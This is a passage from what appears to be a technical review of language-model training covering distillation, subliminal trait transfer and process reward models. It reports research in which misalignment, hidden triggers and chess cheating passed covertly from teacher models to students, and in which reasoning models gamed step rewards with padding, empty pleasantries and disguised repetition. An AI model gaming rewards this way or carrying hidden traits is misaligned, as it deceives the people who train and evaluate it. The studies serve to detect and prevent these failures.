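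Switch Distillation is almost the reverse of Goyal and colleagues' fix, which drops the teacher at low-entropy tokens and keeps it elsewhere. In mid-training, Goyal and colleagues' fix did worse than plain distillation on both reasoning and recall. The two rules may suit different training stages and abilities, but entropy is also an imperfect guide to when to use the teacher. A teacher's probabilities can be spread out because many continuations are reasonable, as after "I work at the", or because there is one right answer that the teacher hasn't learned. The spread is useful to the student in the first case but takes probability away from the correct answer in the second, and entropy alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

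Later training closed the recall gap, mainly because recall fell by 2.8 points in the ordinary student, compared with 1.6 in the plainly distilled student and 1.1 in the one trained with Switch Distillation. The reasoning gains shrank but remained. In this experiment, the finished model from plain distillation scored about seven points higher on reasoning than the ordinary one, with almost the same recall.

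### Storing only a few of the probabilities

Running a large teacher alongside the student slows every training step. A developer can instead run the teacher over the text once, store its probabilities and reuse them for several students. These probabilities take up a lot of storage, because the teacher assigns one to every token in its vocabulary at each position in the text, and a modern vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) calculate that storing the full probabilities for a trillion tokens of text would take 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary.

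Storing only the teacher's few highest probabilities at each position saves storage, but it teaches the student to be overconfident. Suppose the top three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and thousands of others share the remaining 0.2. Dropping the others and rescaling the top three to add up to 1 raises them to 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. Training without the rescaling leads to the same inflated values, because the student's own probabilities must add up to 1 and putting probability on other words doesn't lower the loss.

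Anshumann and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter students on 100 billion tokens, using Llama 3 8B as the teacher. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

| Training target | Next-token loss | Calibration error | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 2.37 | 0.3% | 55.6 |
| Top 12 probabilities | 2.50 | 4.7% | 56.6 |
| Top 50 probabilities | 2.40 | 1.8% | 57.1 |
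| 12 sampled tokens | 2.35 | 0.2% | 57.5 |
| All probabilities | 2.34 | 0.2% | 57.5 |

Keeping only the top 12 probabilities clearly introduced the overconfidence, since students trained on the text alone or on the full distribution showed almost none. The top-12 student also predicted text worse than the student that had no teacher, but scored higher on the benchmarks. In smaller runs with 300-million-parameter students, keeping the top 25 probabilities or fewer gave a higher loss than ordinary training, and keeping the top 300 still gave a slightly higher loss than using the full distribution.

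The remedy is to choose the stored tokens at random, in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, and record how often each comes up. In 50 draws, a token with a probability of 0.5 comes up about 25 times. A token with a probability of 0.002 comes up in about one set of draws in ten, and is then recorded as having a probability of 0.02. Each record is wrong, but the average over many records is the correct 0.002, so the errors tend to cancel, unlike those from dropping the tail. Anshumann and colleagues measured the angle between the gradients from each method and those from the full distribution. It was 4° with 12 sampled tokens, 58° with the 12 most probable tokens and 30° with the 300 most probable.

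Training on the stored samples was about 10% slower than ordinary training for a 300-million-parameter student and about 2% slower for a 3-billion-parameter one. It was 1.7 to 2.6 times as fast as training with the teacher running alongside. These figures exclude the time for the teacher's one pass through the text.

### Whether distillation saves compute

The case for distillation depends largely on whether the teacher's compute is counted. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes about six. Training a 1-billion-parameter student takes about 6 billion operations per token, and running an 8-billion-parameter teacher adds 16 billion, so distillation takes about 3.7 times as much compute per token as ordinary training. By this count, Goyal and colleagues' distilled students, trained on 125 billion tokens,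 used nearly twice as much compute as the ordinary student trained on 250 billion, with similar results over 16 attempts. This count excludes the additional compute needed to train the teacher.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss from its size, its training tokens and its teacher's loss. If a teacher already exists, or will serve many students, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which grows with the student's size. If a developer has to train a new teacher for a single student, ordinary training is the better use of the compute. With enough data or compute, ordinary training reaches a loss at least as low as distillation does.

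One of Anshumann and colleagues' longer runs fits that last result. After 100 billion tokens, far more than a model of its size usually needs, a 300-million-parameter student had a loss of 2.48 with or without a teacher. Despite the equal loss, the distilled version averaged 46.2 on benchmarks, compared with 45.0 for the version trained without a teacher.

Goyal and colleagues reject the accounting behind the claim that distillation offers no advantage at equal compute, a claim they attribute to both Busbridge and colleagues and *MiniPLM*, a 2025 paper by Yuxian Gu and others. They reply that a teacher can run on cheaper chips than training requires, and that developers now often save a teacher's probabilities while training it. They also expect good text to run out before compute does, in which case a developer cannot use the teacher's share of the compute to train on more text.

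In one of the more direct comparisons, Huber and colleagues gave a 1-billion-parameter distilled model fewer training steps to offset the compute used to run its teacher, Llama 4 Scout. The model averaged 53.74% on benchmarks, compared with 49.31% for ordinary training with the same total compute. They did not count the compute Meta had already used to train Llama 4 Scout. The result therefore agrees with Busbridge and colleagues' conclusion for developers who already have a teacher and does not contradict their conclusion for those who don't.

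An existing teacher may need further training on the student's data. When Anshumann and colleagues used Llama 3 8B as the teacher on a new collection of web text, it lowered a small student's loss only from 2.99 to 2.98. After they trained the teacher on that collection for 50 billion tokens, the student's loss fell to 2.96.

### Smaller and less-trained teachers

A teacher that needs less compute would change these calculations, and the strongest teacher does not always produce the best student. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained 24 teachers, one for each combination of four model sizes and six amounts of text. They used each teacher to distil a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. The table shows the student's average relative improvement in benchmark accuracy over ordinary training, for two of the six amounts of teacher training text.

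| Teacher's parameters | Teacher trained on 30 billion tokens | Teacher trained on 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| 3.8 billion | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| 8.0 billion | 4.3% | 2.8% |

Even a teacher that was smaller than the student and had seen less text helped a little. Training the largest teacher ten times as much made the student improve less. Busbridge and colleagues saw a similar effect, known as the capacity gap. As a teacher improves, its probabilities become harder for the student to match, and eventually the student gets worse. In experiments by He and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter teacher also generally produced better students than the 13-billion-parameter one.

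The smaller differences in the table may be unreliable because benchmark accuracy is noisy, a 1% relative gain is less than half a percentage point here, and Lu and Liu report the best of six teacher weights for each kind of test. They also gave every student the same number of tokens without counting the teacher's compute. But perplexity on other kinds of text, which is less noisy, showed the same decline. With the largest teacher, the improvement in perplexity peaked at 8.9% when the teacher had seen 100 billion tokens and fell to 7.2% at 300 billion.

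The best weight to give the teacher depends on its quality. In Lu and Liu's experiments, the weakest teachers worked best at a weight of 0.2, the lowest nonzero weight they tried, and strong ones often worked best at 0.6 to 0.8. The teacher's loss was a good predictor of how well the student would predict more text of the same kind, consistent with Busbridge and colleagues' formula, but a poor predictor of its results on other text and on benchmarks. Goyal and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 8B as teachers. Developers usually distil from the base version, which has had only pretraining, but the version with further reinforcement learning produced the best student, even on general language tests.

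## Traits a student model picks up from its teacher

A teacher can write training text as well as supply probabilities for existing text. A model writes worked solutions faster and more cheaply than people do, and software can discard the wrong ones. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) note in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, first released in 2025, that companies routinely train models on the outputs of their own earlier models or of other companies' models.

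A student may copy faults that are visible in its teacher's text, and developers can filter those out. Cloud and colleagues asked whether a student also picks up traits that the text doesn't show. They call such transfer subliminal learning.

### An owl preference in lists of numbers

Researchers gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a system prompt (a standing instruction that users don't see) telling it that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They asked this teacher to continue lists of numbers and collected 30,000 replies. They removed every reply that wasn't a properly formatted list and kept 10,000 of the rest, which contained only digits, spaces and basic punctuation. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, without the owl instruction, on those 10,000 replies for ten epochs.

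A student trained on lists from a teacher prompted to favour owls answered "owl" more than 60% of the time when asked for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, up from 12% before training. Tests with other animals and with trees gave similar results. A control student trained on lists from GPT-4.1 nano without a system prompt showed no comparable shift. Lists from teachers prompted to favour other animals or trees didn't make students answer "owl" more often either.

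The lists don't seem to contain a readable code for "owl". When the team put the lists in the model's prompt instead of training it on them, its preferences didn't change. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect, so their order mattered.

Cloud and colleagues also tested whether a student picks up misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which earlier research had found makes a model broadly misaligned, so that it expresses harmful aims even in ordinary conversation. This teacher then wrote number lists, and the filter also banned 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student trained on these lists gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time. The original GPT-4.1 never did, and students of teachers trained on harmless code did so less than 1% of the time.

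In a version closer to real practice, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems. The team discarded 56% of the solutions, keeping only correct ones that another model judged harmless. The student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls, and some of its answers recommended murder. The team worded the questions in both tests to resemble the training prompts. This raised the rates, so they probably overstate how often the student would answer this way in ordinary use.

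### Why a shared starting point matters

The same parameters affect many of a network's outputs, so a change that makes a model name owls more often also slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that starts from the parameters the model had before this change can match those numbers by making part of the same change.

Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Its output on number prompts is $a + b$, and its tendency to name owls is $b$. Fine-tuning the teacher raises $b$ by 0.1, so its number output also rises by 0.1. The student starts from the same values and learns only to match the number output. Both parameters affect that output equally, so gradient descent raises each by 0.05, and the student gains half of the teacher's increase in preference for owls. If the student were built differently, its number output might be $a - b$. Matching the same rise would then lower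 $b$ by 0.05, and the student would name owls less often.

Cloud and colleagues prove a general version. Let $\Delta_T$ be a small change to the teacher's parameters, and let $J(x)$ hold the slopes of the network's outputs on input $x$ with respect to each parameter. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta_T$. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its own change $\Delta_S$ satisfies, for a small enough $\Delta_T$,

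$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\|J(x)\Delta_T\|^2\,\right] \ge 0$$

The left side is positive when the two changes point in broadly the same direction. The right side is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative, whatever the inputs are. Unless it is zero, a small enough step by the student also lowers the loss that the teacher was trained on. If the two models start from different parameters, the student moves mainly towards the teacher's original outputs, and the added trait hardly affects its step.

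The theorem covers one small training step on the teacher's full outputs, whereas the experiments used many steps on filtered samples. It also gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which could be too small to notice. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers some experimental support. It describes adding the same random noise to the parameters of both teacher and student. The noise barely changed the model's preferences by itself but made transfer much stronger, as one would expect if accidental connections between parameters carry the trait.

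### When teacher and student start from different models

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, transfer between different models mostly failed. GPT-4.1 nano and the open model Qwen2.5-7B did not reliably pass preferences to each other, and neither did most pairs of GPT models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared start is not strictly necessary. They used Pythia, a family of small open models released in versions with different training histories. The table shows how many students had a higher probability of naming the target animal than every control student. The last column gives those students' median gain over their matched controls.

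| Student's base model compared with the teacher's | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All five shares are well above chance, but the gains between unrelated models are small. In Pythia, the largest of these gains often followed long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

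Transfer between different models was more reliable when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears transferred this way in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names even where the text mentions no animal, so a developer who filters only the text would miss this route. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, excluding animal names from the loss greatly reduced transfer within one model and almost eliminated it from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

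Ordinary prose may also pass more of a model's traits to another model than numbers do. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports, with some caveats, that normal-looking text passed on positive feelings about subjects such as New York City and Stalin across model families.

### Removing the example numbers

Tang and colleagues also tested how much the prompt matters. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 random example numbers for the teacher to continue. They fine-tuned one 160-million-parameter Pythia model with different settings to make 102 teachers, all with a preference for dogs. For each teacher, they trained one student on the full prompts and continuations, and another on the same continuations with the example numbers deleted from the prompts. They repeated this for four lengths of training, which gave 408 matched pairs.

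Deleting the example numbers that the teacher had continued roughly halved the transfer. After ten epochs, students that saw the examples gave "dog" an average probability 28.1 percentage points higher than their controls did, compared with 13.4 points for students that didn't see them. After one epoch, the gains were 6.9 and 2.2 points. The examples were random and the same for every teacher, so they could not have conveyed the preference. Students apparently learned more from the teacher's numbers when they also saw the numbers it had continued. This experiment used one model and one set of student training settings, so the size of the reduction may differ elsewhere.

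In another experiment, the team replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn independently at random, matching only how often the teacher used each number. The random lists retained 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models but only 5–36% in OLMo models. Number frequencies alone can therefore transmit much of a preference in some models, while in others the arrangement of the numbers matters more, as in Cloud and colleagues' shuffling test.

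### Replications and failures

An independent replication found strong transfer in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker transfer in Google's Gemma and almost none in Mistral's Ministral (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The replication also covered other preferences. A Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of replies, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students of teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. These reversals are hard to explain with the theorem, which guarantees nothing about long training on sampled text.

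The strongest challenge comes from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing a model's parameters and training a small set of added ones. Transfer of traits was strongest with a moderate number of added parameters and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. When Qwen's default prompt was used in both training and testing, a student's replies mentioned wolves up to 50.4% of the time. With an empty prompt in testing, the rate was about 13%, not far above the original rate of 8.9%.

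Calling trait transfer an artifact now looks like an overstatement. Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all of a model's parameters with plain gradient descent, though not when they used the more common AdamW algorithm in the same set-up. They also cite Morgulis and Hewitt, who got transfer from full training with a different kind of teacher. A developer could still easily miss a trait by testing the student under the wrong system prompt.

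Results also vary by trait when the training data is natural language. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models trained on a teacher's faithful paraphrases of unrelated text. Of the five animal preferences tested, the students picked up two strongly and two weakly, and showed no detectable sign of the fifth.

### Skills, triggers and cheating

A one-line instruction can give a model a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex traits. They trained a Qwen model to count letters in text, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers improved at counting from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%. A student from another family, Nemotron, gained nothing.

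Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for 90,000 of its number lists answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and for none of the prompts without one. A student trained only on the numbers needed a dataset 50 times as large, and its rate peaked at 17.0%.

The team also altered a teacher model's internal activity so that the model cheated in a chess game that could be won only by tampering. Students trained on its probabilities for number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of unaltered or randomly altered teachers tried to cheat in at most 7.3%.

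A student model can pick up a trait from a model that only grades its outputs. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student with GRPO on its own outputs, so it never saw anything the judge model had written. The student still picked up the judge's hidden trait, but not when they removed the difference in reward between judges. The reward was the probability that the judge gave to the student's list, which carries more information about the judge than a pass or fail would.

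### What the controls compare, and ordinary distillation

In nearly all these experiments, the control student also learned from a model. The controls therefore show that the trait came from that particular teacher, not from training on numbers or on model outputs in general. Testing whether distillation produces worse behaviour than training on human-written data would require another student, trained on people's answers to the same prompts, and none of these studies included one. Human writing has its own biases, so the result isn't obvious. The controls are mildly reassuring about distillation itself, since students of unmodified teachers mostly stayed close to the original model on the traits tested.

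The experiments most resemble a company training a new version of a model on an older version's outputs, because the two versions may share a base model. They are less relevant to a small model trained from scratch or on a competitor's text, since number lists transfer little of a trait between unrelated models. Commercial training data are also far more varied than 10,000 lists of numbers. Dubiński and colleagues think commercial data could strengthen transfer by overlapping with the trait, but they didn't test this and don't claim to have shown that the effect matters in production. Variety could also weaken transfer, which fell sharply when Tang and colleagues mixed an unmodified model's numbers into their artificial lists.

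A developer can test a teacher for known faults before it writes any data, but unknown faults are harder to test for. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* notes that nobody can yet reliably predict which traits a training run will pass on. Inspecting the data may not help much. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed machine-learning researchers ordinary-looking datasets and asked which behaviour each would induce. The researchers were right 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing, while a leading language model was right 86% of the time.

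Ye and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding, made after deployment, that a dataset of business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. This shows that harmless-looking data can have side effects in a commercial model, but it isn't evidence of subliminal learning. Such evidence would require tracing the dishonesty to a teacher model that was already dishonest.

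## Rewarding each step of a language model's reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of words of working (its chain of thought) before it answers. The baseline training objective checks only the final answer and gives the whole attempt one score, usually 1 or 0, so the individual steps go ungraded. The altered objective adds a score for each step, or uses step scores instead of the answer score. These step scores come from a process reward model, a separate neural network that reads the working, and they let training favour the steps that helped and discourage the one that went wrong.

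The main promise of rewarding each step is faster learning. Suppose a model gets eight steps right and the ninth wrong. Training that rewards only the final answer makes all nine steps less likely, and the model needs many more attempts to learn that the first eight were sound. Accurate step scores identify the sound steps immediately, which shortens the reward horizon from the whole attempt to a single step. They also provide a training signal when every attempt in a group fails.

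### What the step scores measure

Software usually splits an attempt into steps at line breaks. The scorer learns from solutions with a label on each step. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that these labels show whether a step is correct, but not necessarily whether the model is on the right path. A true but useless remark can therefore count as a good step.

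Human labels are expensive, so many developers generate labels automatically. They cut a solution off after some step, have a model finish it several times, and label the step correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. This test is lenient enough to pass steps that add nothing. If the model solves a problem from scratch one time in ten, such a step would still be labelled correct with probability $1 - 0.9^8 = 0.57$ when the model makes eight attempts.

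### Paying for extra steps

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards in an attempt. Ten trivial steps at 0.9 each earn 9, while three useful steps at 0.95 each earn 2.85. Even with another 5 for a correct answer, the useful attempt totals 7.85, so the padded one still scores higher. The agent that rode its bicycle in circles collected its bonus in the same way.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. Their scorer was trained on automatically generated labels for each step. When they added step scores to the answer reward, the model's attempts became much longer, with many more steps. Given a number sequence and asked for its tenth term, the model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve" without working anything out, and these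 scored 0.93 or more. Later steps consisted of a single word or an emoji. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but each one still raised the total, which reached 146.

The table gives accuracy on MATH when the model always outputs its most likely next token. Gao and colleagues trained for five epochs, but with plain step scores accuracy fell so far that they reported a result from early in training.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
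|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Answer and step scores, after one epoch | 11.16% |
| Answer and normalized step scores, after two epochs | 29.66% |
| Answer and normalized step scores, after five epochs | 12.36% |
| Answer and step scores with Clip | 30.30% |
| Answer and step scores with Delta | 30.68% |
| Answer and step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

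This comparison is close to a matched control, and rewarding each step clearly introduced the padding. A learned scorer alone isn't enough to cause it. When the team added a network that scored only the complete solution, accuracy was 30.57% and attempts were about as long as with the answer reward alone.

### Bounding the total

Gao and colleagues' remedies, Clip and Delta, limit what an attempt can earn from its steps. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step score $r_k$ and removes anything above zero:

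$$r'_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.95, the three useful steps receive a total reward of 0 and the ten trivial steps receive a total of −0.5. Extra steps can never raise the total reward, and poor ones lower it.

Delta pays each step the difference between its own score and the next one's. The next-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last gets nothing because the answer check already covers it. For an attempt with $K$ steps, the sum telescopes:

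$$(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + \dots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1} = r_1$$

The ten trivial steps now earn 0.9 and the three useful ones 0.95. Delta resembles a potential-based bonus, but it isn't strictly neutral because its total still depends on the first step, which the model chooses. That choice can change the total by at most 1 point, though, and a correct answer earned 5 in these experiments.

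Two simpler remedies, dividing the scores by the number of steps and subtracting a fixed amount for each step, did worse in tests on artificially padded solutions. With either one, a solution that repeated its last sentence could still rank above the original.

The repaired reward did no harm but brought little benefit. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding Clip and Delta changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 points compared with answer-only reward. Accuracy rose by up to 1.8 points when the models sampled their words at random. Gao and colleagues report no saving in training time, though saving time was much of the reason for scoring steps.

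### Scoring an attempt by its worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes the collapse of training to adding up the step scores. Its scorer was trained on PRM800K, a set of solutions in which people had graded each step, and was better at finding the first error in a solution than earlier scorers on the same test. But training a model on the sum of its scores still collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.5% before training, so better labels alone evidently don't prevent the collapse. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the scorer's mistakes add up along with its scores.

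Their alternative, called PURE, values an attempt by its lowest step score, since one bad step is enough to ruin a solution. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that score as its credit, and later steps get zero. When scores are summed instead, a step's credit is its own score plus all later scores. In the example below, the third step is wrong.

| Step | Score | Credit when scores add up | Credit under the worst-step rule |
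|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

Addition gives even the wrong step positive credit, because a step that looks good follows it. In practice, PURE keeps the ordinary addition but first reweights the scores:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

With $T = 0.1$, the value the team used, almost all the weight in the example goes to the third step.

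The rule made step scores usable. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on step scores alone reached an average of 49.3% across five tests, and training on answer checks alone reached 48.3%. Combining step scores with answer checks on a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%. Most of the gain came from one small test, AMC23, where the combined run scored 82.5% and the other two runs each scored 60%. On the remaining four tests, the combined run averaged 46.0%, against 45.3% for answer checks alone. The combination also scored highest with two other starting models, so its advantage is probably real but smaller than the difference in the five-test averages.

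Runs with scores for each reasoning step needed about 30% as many training steps as the answer-only run to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, a standard selection of 500 problems from MATH. The saving in compute must be smaller, because a 7-billion-parameter scorer must first be trained and then process every attempt. The runs that used few or no answer checks also needed fewer reference answers.

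### Plans, single steps and "Happy Birthday"

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which step scores went wrong.

When the step scores were added together, the model planned without solving the problem. For one trigonometry problem, it wrote seven steps with headings, naming the identities it might use, but never substituted any numbers. The scorer gave high scores to planning steps, and adding the scores increased their advantage over steps that risked an arithmetic error.

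In another version, the model stopped writing the blank lines that separated steps, so its entire solution became one step. It did this because of the baseline, the average that training subtracts from each reward. The team had calculated the baseline per step, so an attempt with more steps lost more. Calculating it per token fixed the problem.

The last failure was an attempt with no solution, such as "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or an empty reply. It appeared in every run that relied on step scores alone, even with the worst-step rule. In the main example it began at training step 270, and the share of correct answers fell sharply while the step reward kept rising. Cheng and colleagues point out that the scorer reads from left to right, so it scores the pleasantry without any information about whether a solution follows. The worst-step rule may also contribute, because adding a step can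 only lower an attempt's minimum score. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems prevented the failure in the main runs.

A separate run, with a different starting model (Qwen2.5-7B) and double the weight on step scores, collapsed at step 365 despite having answer checks. From step 361, the answer checker began to accept some very long, repetitive attempts as correct. Five updates later, rewards and accuracy dropped sharply. The team gave zero reward to attempts that a repetition detector flagged, but this hardly helped, because the model began to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the detector missed.

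Most of these failures were absent under answer-only reward, because a greeting, a string of emoji or a plan without a result earns nothing when only the answer counts. The cause of the collapse at step 365 is less clear, since the repetitive attempts got past the answer checker, which answer-only training also uses. Cheng and colleagues report no such collapse when they trained the same starting model on answers alone, but they didn't test how much the doubled step scores contributed.

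### Estimating the chance that the reasoning is still sound

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, changed what the scorer predicts. Their conditional reward model estimates $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ makes the first fatal mistake, given that every earlier step was sound. The reward for the step is

$$r_t = \log(1 - h_t)$$

Adding these rewards is harmless in principle. Each reward is the logarithm of the estimated probability that a step is sound, so it is never above zero, and the sum is the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole attempt is sound. Three steps with a 5% risk each have a total reward of −0.15, which corresponds to an 86% chance of success. Ten steps with a 10% risk each total −1.05, or a 35% chance.

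Zhang and colleagues derive the formula from the potential-based theorem, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to the finished method because its bonuses don't cancel out over an attempt, as potential-based bonuses do. Their total varies with the attempt's estimated chance of success. When the team trained without checking answers, that estimate was the whole reward, so the result depended on its accuracy.

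They also measured repetition. Their repeat score is the share of two-word sequences in a response that are repeats, or the same share for three-word sequences, whichever is larger. If a response consists of "the sum is nine" ten times, it has 39 two-word sequences but four different ones, so the score is $1 - 4/39 = 0.90$. With ordinary step scores, this measure rose almost to its maximum of 1 while the reward climbed and accuracy fell, whereas training stayed stable with the conditional rewards. The measure would miss repetition in different words, which Cheng and colleagues' detector also missed.

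The table shows the average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks for models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Reward | Without answer checks | With answer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | – | 43.7% |
| Ordinary step scores | 36.9% | – |
| Worst-step rule (PURE) | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| Conditional rewards | 48.5% | 49.7% |

The conditional model beat answer-only training with no answer checks during reinforcement learning, though its scorer had learned from solutions labelled for the final answer and the first wrong step. Differences of a few points are uncertain. On the 2024 AIME, the conditional model scored 43.3% without answer checks and 33.3% with them, a difference of three of the 30 problems.

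When Zhang and colleagues used $1 - h_t$ instead of its logarithm, or took the logarithm of ordinary step scores, responses shrank drastically and accuracy on MATH-500 was 71.4%, compared with 77.8% for the full method. The logarithm of an ordinary step score between 0 and 1 can't exceed zero either, so reward hacking can occur even when extra steps can't raise the total reward.

### Step rewards learned from final answers

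*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed case for step rewards. It argues that answer-only reward wastes attempts, gives no guidance on which steps mattered, and can reward faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. The last of these is a fault in the reference objective, and a survey of reward models, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), gives some evidence that step scores can reduce it. In an experiment by Uesato and others on choosing among finished solutions, step-based and answer-based scorers led to similar rates of wrong answers (14.1% and 14.8%), but the step-based scorer cut errors in the reasoning from 4.4% to 3.5%. Because the scores weren't used for training, the experiment doesn't show that training on them would bring the same improvement.

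Cui and colleagues blame hacking mainly on scorers that stay fixed while the policy changes. Updating an ordinary scorer would require fresh step labels throughout training, which would be far too expensive. Their method, PRIME, needs only the answer checks that the developer already has. The scorer is a second language model, and the reward for each token compares its probability under the scorer, $\pi_\phi$, with its probability under a frozen reference model, $\pi_{ref}$:

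$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t)}{\pi_{ref}(y_t)}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token, both probabilities depend on the text before it, and $\beta$ sets the scale. After each batch, training adjusts the scorer so that the total of these rewards is high for correct attempts and low for wrong ones. A token that is common in correct attempts then tends to earn a positive reward. If the policy starts producing worthless text that scores well, the answer checks mark those attempts as wrong, and the next update lowers their score.

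The idea builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which showed that training on final outcomes alone can produce a step scorer. Adding step labels to that scorer's training did not improve it further.

PRIME reached the same training reward as answer-only training with 2.5 times fewer samples, and its final training reward was 6.9% higher. After 240 updates, it averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, against 36.9% for answer-only training. Zhang and colleagues later measured a much smaller gap, 44.5% against 43.7%. As with PURE, the saving in compute is smaller than the saving in samples, because the scorer must also process and learn from every attempt.

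### Use in 2026

In early 2025, Cui and colleagues wrote that the leading models relied mainly on checkable outcomes and had not shown meaningful progress with denser rewards. Cheng and colleagues add that the Chinese developer DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Research has continued, but there is no clear public evidence that the largest commercial models now train on step scores. Liu and colleagues' survey, since updated to include work from 2026, still describes the need for step scores in reinforcement learning as debated. One argument against step scores is that they often add little information to what final outcomes already provide.

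Recent methods tend to use step scores to supplement an answer check, not replace it. In Liu and colleagues' PAPO, training on step scores alone led to hacking and collapse, so the final method uses them only to rank correct attempts. ARBOR, a method for search agents, adds step scores when all the attempts in a group have the same outcome and would otherwise provide no training signal. Other projects apply step scores to tool use and long conversations, where a single reward at the end gives even less guidance. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a scorer without step labels or answer checks, and also uses it as a reward for reinforcement learning.

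Designers now commonly limit the total reward as well. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) rewards a model for reaching points in a reference solution, with a total between 0 and 1. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models often repeat early steps that earn partial credit. Its example reward gives a correct answer 1 point regardless of the step scores and deducts 0.3 from an unsuccessful attempt that loops.

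*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is more optimistic about process reward models than these experiments justify. It rates them as harder to hack than answer-based reward models and argues that potential-based shaping makes them a principled choice. The shaping argument holds for rewards that are differences in potential, but the summed scores that failed in the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues were not differences of this kind. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a scorer that rewards plausible steps can make a model sound correct while it becomes less reliable.

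## Penalizing long reasoning

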